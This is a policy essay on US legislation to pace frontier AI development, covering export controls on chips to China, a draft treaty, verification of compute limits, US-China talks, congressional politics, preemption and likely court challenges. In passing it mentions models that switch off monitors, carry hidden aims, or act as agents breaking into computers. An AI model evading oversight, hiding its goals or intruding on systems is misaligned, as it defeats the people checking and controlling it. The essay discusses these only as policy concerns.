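AI labs need chips to run experiments, train models and serve customers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. If a law froze the American total and China's doubled every year, China would catch up in four years. If China's grew fivefold a year, it would catch up in about 1.7 years. Export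 controls on chips that slow China's growth can therefore make a cap on American computing power much less risky.

The United States has alternately loosened and tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips but none had shipped, and that Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. On November 16 the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. The new rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States (Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). The AI OVERWATCH Act, now before Congress, would permanently ban both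 sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

According to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), these restrictions and a crackdown on distillation could increase the Chinese lag to as much as nine months. The two extra months would be useful, but Chinese labs would still catch up before the end of a one-year pause if they kept their present pace.

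The controls may not last either. Trump has suggested that Nvidia could sell China its more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist. China is also building its own chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that this was why Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, although he thinks China's chipmakers are probably many years behind (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

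### A draft treaty

A treaty could make the lead less important, because both countries would slow down. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, drafted one in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China.

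The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the Sanders-Casar threshold and about a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated total. Developers would have to declare runs above 10²² and let inspectors monitor them. Owners would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and keep it in a monitored facility. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

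The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using today's models. But it would also ban research that makes superintelligence easier to build, since better algorithms would otherwise undermine the limit. This ban would be the hardest part to check, because a few people with ordinary computers can work on an algorithm. It could also catch alignment research that happens to make models more capable. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

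### How states could check each other

Checking compliance with a treaty that covers only release would be fairly simple, because a lab cannot sell a model widely in secret. Training and internal use are much harder to observe. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect forbidden training and hidden data centres, along with ways to evade each. The table covers the four main kinds.

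| Method | What it can show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Counting chips** | How much computing power a country has bought or made | Smuggled chips, undeclared factories, and what the chips are doing |
| **Inspecting data centres** | Whether a declared site is running forbidden training | Hidden sites, and training disguised as permitted work |
| **Monitoring power use** | Large sites that nobody declared | Small sites, and the purpose of the electricity |
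| **Reporting by insiders** | Secret projects and attempts to mislead inspectors | Projects whose staff are loyal, afraid or unaware of the whole plan |

Inspectors would start counting chips at the few factories that make advanced ones, then follow each chip to its owner. Small errors would matter, because if inspectors tracked 99% of a million chips, the missing 10,000 could perform 10²⁴ operations in about three days. Inspectors would also have to count the chips that China had bought, smuggled or made before the treaty began.

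Inspectors inside a data centre could compare its records with the work its chips are doing. They would need enough access to recognize training, but a lab would not want a foreign government to see its weights or methods. Monitoring equipment on the chips could address this by reporting only whether a training run broke the limit, but neither country would accept equipment that it suspected the other of having altered.

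Power monitoring needs less cooperation, because satellites can detect large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, 100,000 chips need 150 megawatts, which is hard to hide. A thousand chips need only 1.5 megawatts, about as much as a small factory, yet they could perform 10²⁴ operations in 29 days.

Insiders can report things that monitoring equipment cannot detect, such as an order to hide a training run. Protection and rewards would encourage them to come forward, but a government determined to cheat would choose its staff carefully and punish leaks. The other side would also have to confirm any report, because it might be mistaken or planted.

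The methods work better together. Inspections of declared sites would miss a hidden one, but a chip count may show that some chips are missing, or the site's staff may report it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks, which rely on security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices, and people. The paper cautions that many of the necessary tools have not been built or properly tested.

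Detection has to be fast as well as broad. If the methods together had a 20% chance of finding a secret project each month, they would have a 59% chance of finding it within four months. That may be too slow for the self-suspending law, which worked only if the government reacted within about 4.7 months. Governments could improve these odds by developing the tools now, without waiting for a treaty, as the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* asked.

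### China's rules and its reaction to pacing

China already has a form of approval before release. Measures in force since August 2023 require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversees this process, which largely concerns forbidden content, including political content. The measures also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China. They would therefore not prevent an accident like the Hugging Face attack.

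These measures give Beijing a way to delay a release if it wants to add alignment tests. In September 2025, Chinese standards bodies published a voluntary framework that names loss of human control as a risk, so Chinese officials are familiar with the concern. Neither the measures nor the framework requires Chinese labs to slow down when American labs do.

The Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party's People's Daily, called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook" two days after he published it (The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026)). The newspaper objected in particular to the ban on chip sales, the crackdown on distillation, and tighter security against the theft of model weights. It accused Amodei of wanting to strangle Chinese AI first and negotiate a slowdown later (La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU* (2026)). It also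 warned that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI.

The editorial is not a statement of government policy, and its complaints concern the terms of a slowdown more than the idea. But they show that two of the replies to the objection conflict. Export controls give one country time to slow down, but they make China less willing to join the slowdown. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures against the November chip rule. Washington could offer to relax some controls in return for inspections, but the few orders for H200s suggest that China would not value older chips much as a concession.

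### The US–China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Later that month, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the two governments announced regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

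More than a week before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Bessent said the two presidents agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xi called for both countries to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Neither side announced any limit on training or release, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

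The incident channel could still be useful. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said one likely reason for a warning would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. But both governments would first need domestic rules that make AI companies report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. California already requires such reports, and the FRONTIER Act would require them nationwide. Congress could therefore put the US reporting rules in place without waiting for China to agree to slow down.

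## Could such a law be passed, upheld and enforced?

Congress can pass a law without China's agreement, but the bill needs either President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The law then has to survive in court, and somebody has to be able to enforce it.

### The votes

Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the Congress that meets in January 2027, according to Lau and colleagues. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to vote with them.

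Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 of the 44 Republican senators (a quarter) would have to vote against the president. So would 28 to 31 Republican representatives (about one in six), depending on how many of the three seats missing from that count Democrats won.

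In January 2021, Congress mustered the two-thirds majorities needed to override Trump's veto of the annual defence bill. On November 9, 2026, the Senate voted 73 to 25, also more than two-thirds, to advance a bill on energy permits that would also protect electricity customers from the costs of data centers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But cheaper electricity is easy to support, and a vote to hold back the leading American models would challenge the president much more directly.

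Voters favor regulation. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Neither poll included a question on whether people would accept a two-year wait for better models.

A bill that Trump would sign has better prospects than one that needs Congress to override his veto. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Associated Press that Democrats might benefit from matching their proposals to the legislative framework the White House published in March. In it, the White House asks Congress to protect children, hold down electricity prices, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach people to use AI. A bill could do all of that without giving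 alignment researchers more time. To get limits on frontier models, Democrats would have to offer Trump something he wants, most obviously preemption of state AI laws.

### Preemption as the bargaining chip

Preemption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. The White House and much of the industry want it, but Congress has rejected it twice. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to add preemption to the next defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

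The administration then tried to do it alone. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that a president has no power to erase state laws. But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May, before any court had ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department. The threat of a lawsuit can evidently weaken a state law even if no court ever tests the legal theory behind it.

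Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, opposed this (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission, including Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (quoted in Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

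The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, has a narrower clause that would bar states from adding their own duties on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November rewrite, which Obernolte has not accepted, would change this to "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal one and override weaker ones.

The difference matters to the labs. Suppose the federal law gives them 72 hours to report an incident, California gives them 15 days, and a third state gives them 24 hours. Under the July clause, they would have 72 hours everywhere. Under a floor, the federal deadline would replace California's but not the third state's, so a lab operating nationwide would have to be able to report within 24 hours. A floor would also let a state require approval before release. Under the July clause, a court would have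 to decide whether such a requirement counted as auditing or verification.

The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, though few of these would have concerned frontier models.

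A deal on federal preemption is possible. Doug Fiefia, the Republican legislator from Utah, wants states to keep control of deepfakes, fraud and children's safety, and wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, according to Keith. He objects to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". People who want a slowdown could accept preemption on frontier safety in exchange for a federal power to stop a model, since no state law now contains such a power. Trading the state laws for disclosure rules alone would be a bad deal, because it would give up the chance of stricter state laws just after Democrats took full control of six more state governments.

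### Committees and the calendar

Congress also has to decide which committees handle the subject. The June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, so its drafters split it up. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, and that none had reached the floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow", hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined bill in December.

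A single AI committee might be faster. Hakeem Jeffries, the next speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel in the House, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions. On December 1 Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not said whether he supports one.

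Any bill not passed by the time this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. The AI measure most likely to pass before then is a limit on chip exports to China, attached to the annual defence bill. Jeffries and the current speaker, Mike Johnson, both support adding one. Such a limit would make an American slowdown less risky by holding back Chinese labs, but it would not slow any American lab.

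### From SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

States have moved faster than Congress, but still slowly. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, then a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut their models down. The legislature passed it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, arguing that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, which requires disclosure but does not include the release ban.

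New York then took up the idea with the RAISE Act, which Alex Bores introduced in March 2025. The legislature passed it in June, and in December Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version without the ban on release. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Almost three years separate the introduction of California's SB 1047 from the start of New York's law, and neither state kept the provision that could have held a model back. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds the same pattern among state bills generally, with the strictest failing and modest ones that mirrored what companies already did becoming law. Wiener, who won a seat in the US House in November, now wants federal safety requirements with independently verified standards.

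The RAISE Act takes effect about 18 months after the legislature voted on it. At METR's doubling time of four months, the tasks AI can complete become about 23 times as long in that period (4.5 doublings). If legislators voted with two-hour tasks in mind, the law would take effect when models could handle tasks of about 45 hours. Some duties, such as reporting a serious incident, don't go out of date this way, but a list of dangerous abilities or a compute threshold easily could.

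The campaign group Irreplaceable proposes halting all frontier AI development. Its director told the Associated Press that this would give Congress time to write a high-quality law. But unless the labs stopped voluntarily, Congress would first have to pass a law requiring the halt.

### Leaving the details to an agency

Congress could instead write the powers into a statute and let an agency set the tests, which officials could then change without a new vote. This is the sensible way to regulate something that changes every few months, but agencies have delays too.

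*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes the usual path of a major federal rule. The White House budget office reviews the draft for up to 90 days, the public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the budget office can take another 90 days to review the final version. These steps can last 240 days, long enough for two doublings, not counting the time the agency needs to draft the rule and answer the comments. If the agency also wants to send the same questions to ten or more companies, it needs separate approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Mark and Scher say this can take 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268 when the budget office's review is included.

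They want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from most of this. Agencies can already skip public comment for "good cause", and a 2012 government survey found that a third of federal rules had appeared without notice. Relying on this exception is risky, since a federal judge blocked the COVID-19 mask mandate for public transport partly because the agency had misused the exception. A short statutory deadline, such as the FRONTIER Act's 180 days, is safer, although that bill still requires public comment, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan.

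The statute would also have to say explicitly that the agency may block a model's release, and a ban on internal use would have to be just as explicit. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide questions of major economic or political importance. Two years later, in *Loper Bright*, it ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency could require approval of frontier models.

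Courts also strike down rules that are "arbitrary and capricious", meaning the agency ignored an important part of the problem or cannot support its choice with evidence. A readiness test is especially vulnerable to this challenge. If an agency refuses a model because evaluators suspect it has hidden aims, the lab can point out that no accepted test for such aims exists. Refusing a model because it helped testers design a pathogen would be easier to defend, since a judge can follow that evidence.

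### Three grounds for a lawsuit

Mark is a researcher at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and Scher is the lead author of the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both want to constrain dangerous AI, so a lab's lawyers would be less sanguine than they are. They examine challenges under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, under administrative law, and under the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees due process and equal protection. (The Fifth Amendment imposes much the same limits on the federal government.)

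| Ground of challenge | How Mark and Scher rate it |
|---|---|
| **Free speech**, against approval before release | The government would probably win, if the procedure has proper safeguards |
| **Free speech**, against secrecy for AI research | Courts would presume the law unconstitutional |
| **Administrative law** | The largest obstacle to approval rules, which need a new act of Congress and fast rulemaking |
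| **Due process** | A negligible concern, if the law is clear about when a lab gains a right to its licence |
| **Equal protection** | Highly unlikely to succeed, unless officials single out one lab arbitrarily |

#### Is publishing a model speech?

The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as an academic project, challenged a rule requiring him to get a licence before publishing it. Lower courts sided with him because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. Mark and Scher infer that courts would probably protect the algorithms used to train a model, which engineers read and discuss, but not the weights, which only instruct a machine. They also expect courts to treat text that a person writes with a model's help as that person's own protected speech. A lab could therefore argue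 that a ban on release restricts its users' speech.

Even then, the government could probably require approval. A rule that stops speech before it happens is called a prior restraint, and courts accept one in the form of a licensing scheme if

- the standards for approval are clear,
- officials decide promptly,
- the applicant can go to court, and
- the government has to justify a refusal.

How closely a judge examines the scheme depends on what the tests look for. A test of whether a model gives instructions for a bioweapon concerns the content of its answers, so the government might have to meet a demanding standard and show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The Supreme Court found that standard met in 2010, when it upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups even peaceful training, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. Mark and Scher think biological weapons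 fit this precedent well, but that some judges might find loss of control too abstract. Many alignment tests, however, concern conduct, such as whether a model switches off a monitor. This is an advantage because courts are more lenient towards rules on what software does than towards rules on the content it produces.

An outright moratorium would be harder to defend than a licensing requirement, because a lab would have no way to earn permission. The Sanders-Casar pause has this weakness until its new department starts work.

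Laws that made AI research secret would be the most vulnerable in court. When the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, it failed to show the "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage required. A federal judge did stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the case ended without a higher court's ruling after a newspaper printed similar material. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. The attack on Hugging Face is at least some evidence of harm, but it would not show that publishing a paper on training methods leads directly to a disaster. The research ban in Scher's draft treaty would face this problem in the United States.

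#### What hearing is a refused lab owed?

Due process protects only existing entitlements, so whether a lab is owed a hearing depends on what it already has. The Supreme Court held in 1972 that a professor whose one-year contract had run out was owed no hearing, because he had no right to a second year. A lab applying to release a new model is in a similar position, though it might argue that the money it has spent gives it a stronger claim. If a judge treated the refusal as a restraint on speech, the lab would still be entitled to a prompt decision and judicial review.

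A lab has a much better claim if the government wants to withdraw its approved model. The Supreme Court ruled in 1971 that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether the driver might be at fault. Courts weigh three things: how much the owner stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake, and the burden that extra safeguards would place on the government. They make an exception for emergencies, and a 1908 decision let Chicago seize spoiled food before hearing from its owner. Mark and Scher expect the exception to cover a model that poses an imminent danger. If they are right, the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders, which can take effect before a hearing, should be upheld.

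Congress could reduce the risk by making licences expire unless labs renew them, so that no lab acquires a permanent right to sell a model. It should also require officials to record their reasons, because a lab can win an equal protection case by showing that officials treated it differently from similar labs without a rational basis. The Fable 5 directive is the kind of action that could prompt such a claim.

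Mark and Scher don't address whether the government would have to compensate a lab for a model the law bars it from releasing, which would be expensive. They also say little about timing. A judge can suspend a law while a case proceeds, so even a weak challenge could deprive alignment researchers of months of the time the law was meant to give them.

### Who would enforce it

CAISI's budget is about $15 million a year, which Sexton considers too small to assess models systematically. Anthropic's reported contract with Accenture is worth about 13 times as much per year and covers only Anthropic. Testing for rare failures is especially costly. Ruling out a one-in-a-million fault would take 3 million scenarios, which at an assumed price of $1 each would use up a fifth of CAISI's annual budget.

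The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI through fiscal 2029, and the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, has called for the same amount. So money for testing has support in both parties. But an authorization only permits the spending, and Congress would have to provide the money in a separate bill. Critics from left and right call CAISI understaffed, and the money would not immediately fix that, because CAISI would be competing with the labs for the same few specialists.

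CAISI also depends on labs to volunteer their models, and its parent agency, NIST, can write standards but cannot punish anyone for ignoring them. A law could require labs to give access and fine those that refuse. Testers would still rely on the lab to hand over the right version of a model and explain how it works, so they would need enough expertise to notice when something was missing.

Politics could still influence a better-funded agency. Under the June draft, the Commerce Secretary would appoint CAISI's director, according to DLA Piper. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would appoint the under secretary who writes the rules and licenses the auditors, and would personally decide on emergency orders. The president can fire the Secretary at will, so a president who opposed a slowdown could prevent one without changing the law, by choosing officials who would never judge a risk to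 be imminent.

The department's record on chip exports shows why this worries people. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick influenced his decisions. The inquiry doesn't prove that they did, but the same Secretary would have the power to stop a model made by one of Nvidia's largest customers.

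Congress could give the decision to a bipartisan commission whose members serve fixed terms. This would help less than it once would have, because the Supreme Court has, since 2020, cut back Congress's power to protect such officials from dismissal by the president.

State attorneys general are harder for the White House to control. The FRONTIER Act would let those who opt in receive the labs' incident reports and sue labs that break their disclosure and audit duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. California could then sue a lab that hid an incident even if the federal government chose not to. But the bill gives states no role in emergency orders, so only the Commerce Secretary could use it to stop the lab's model.
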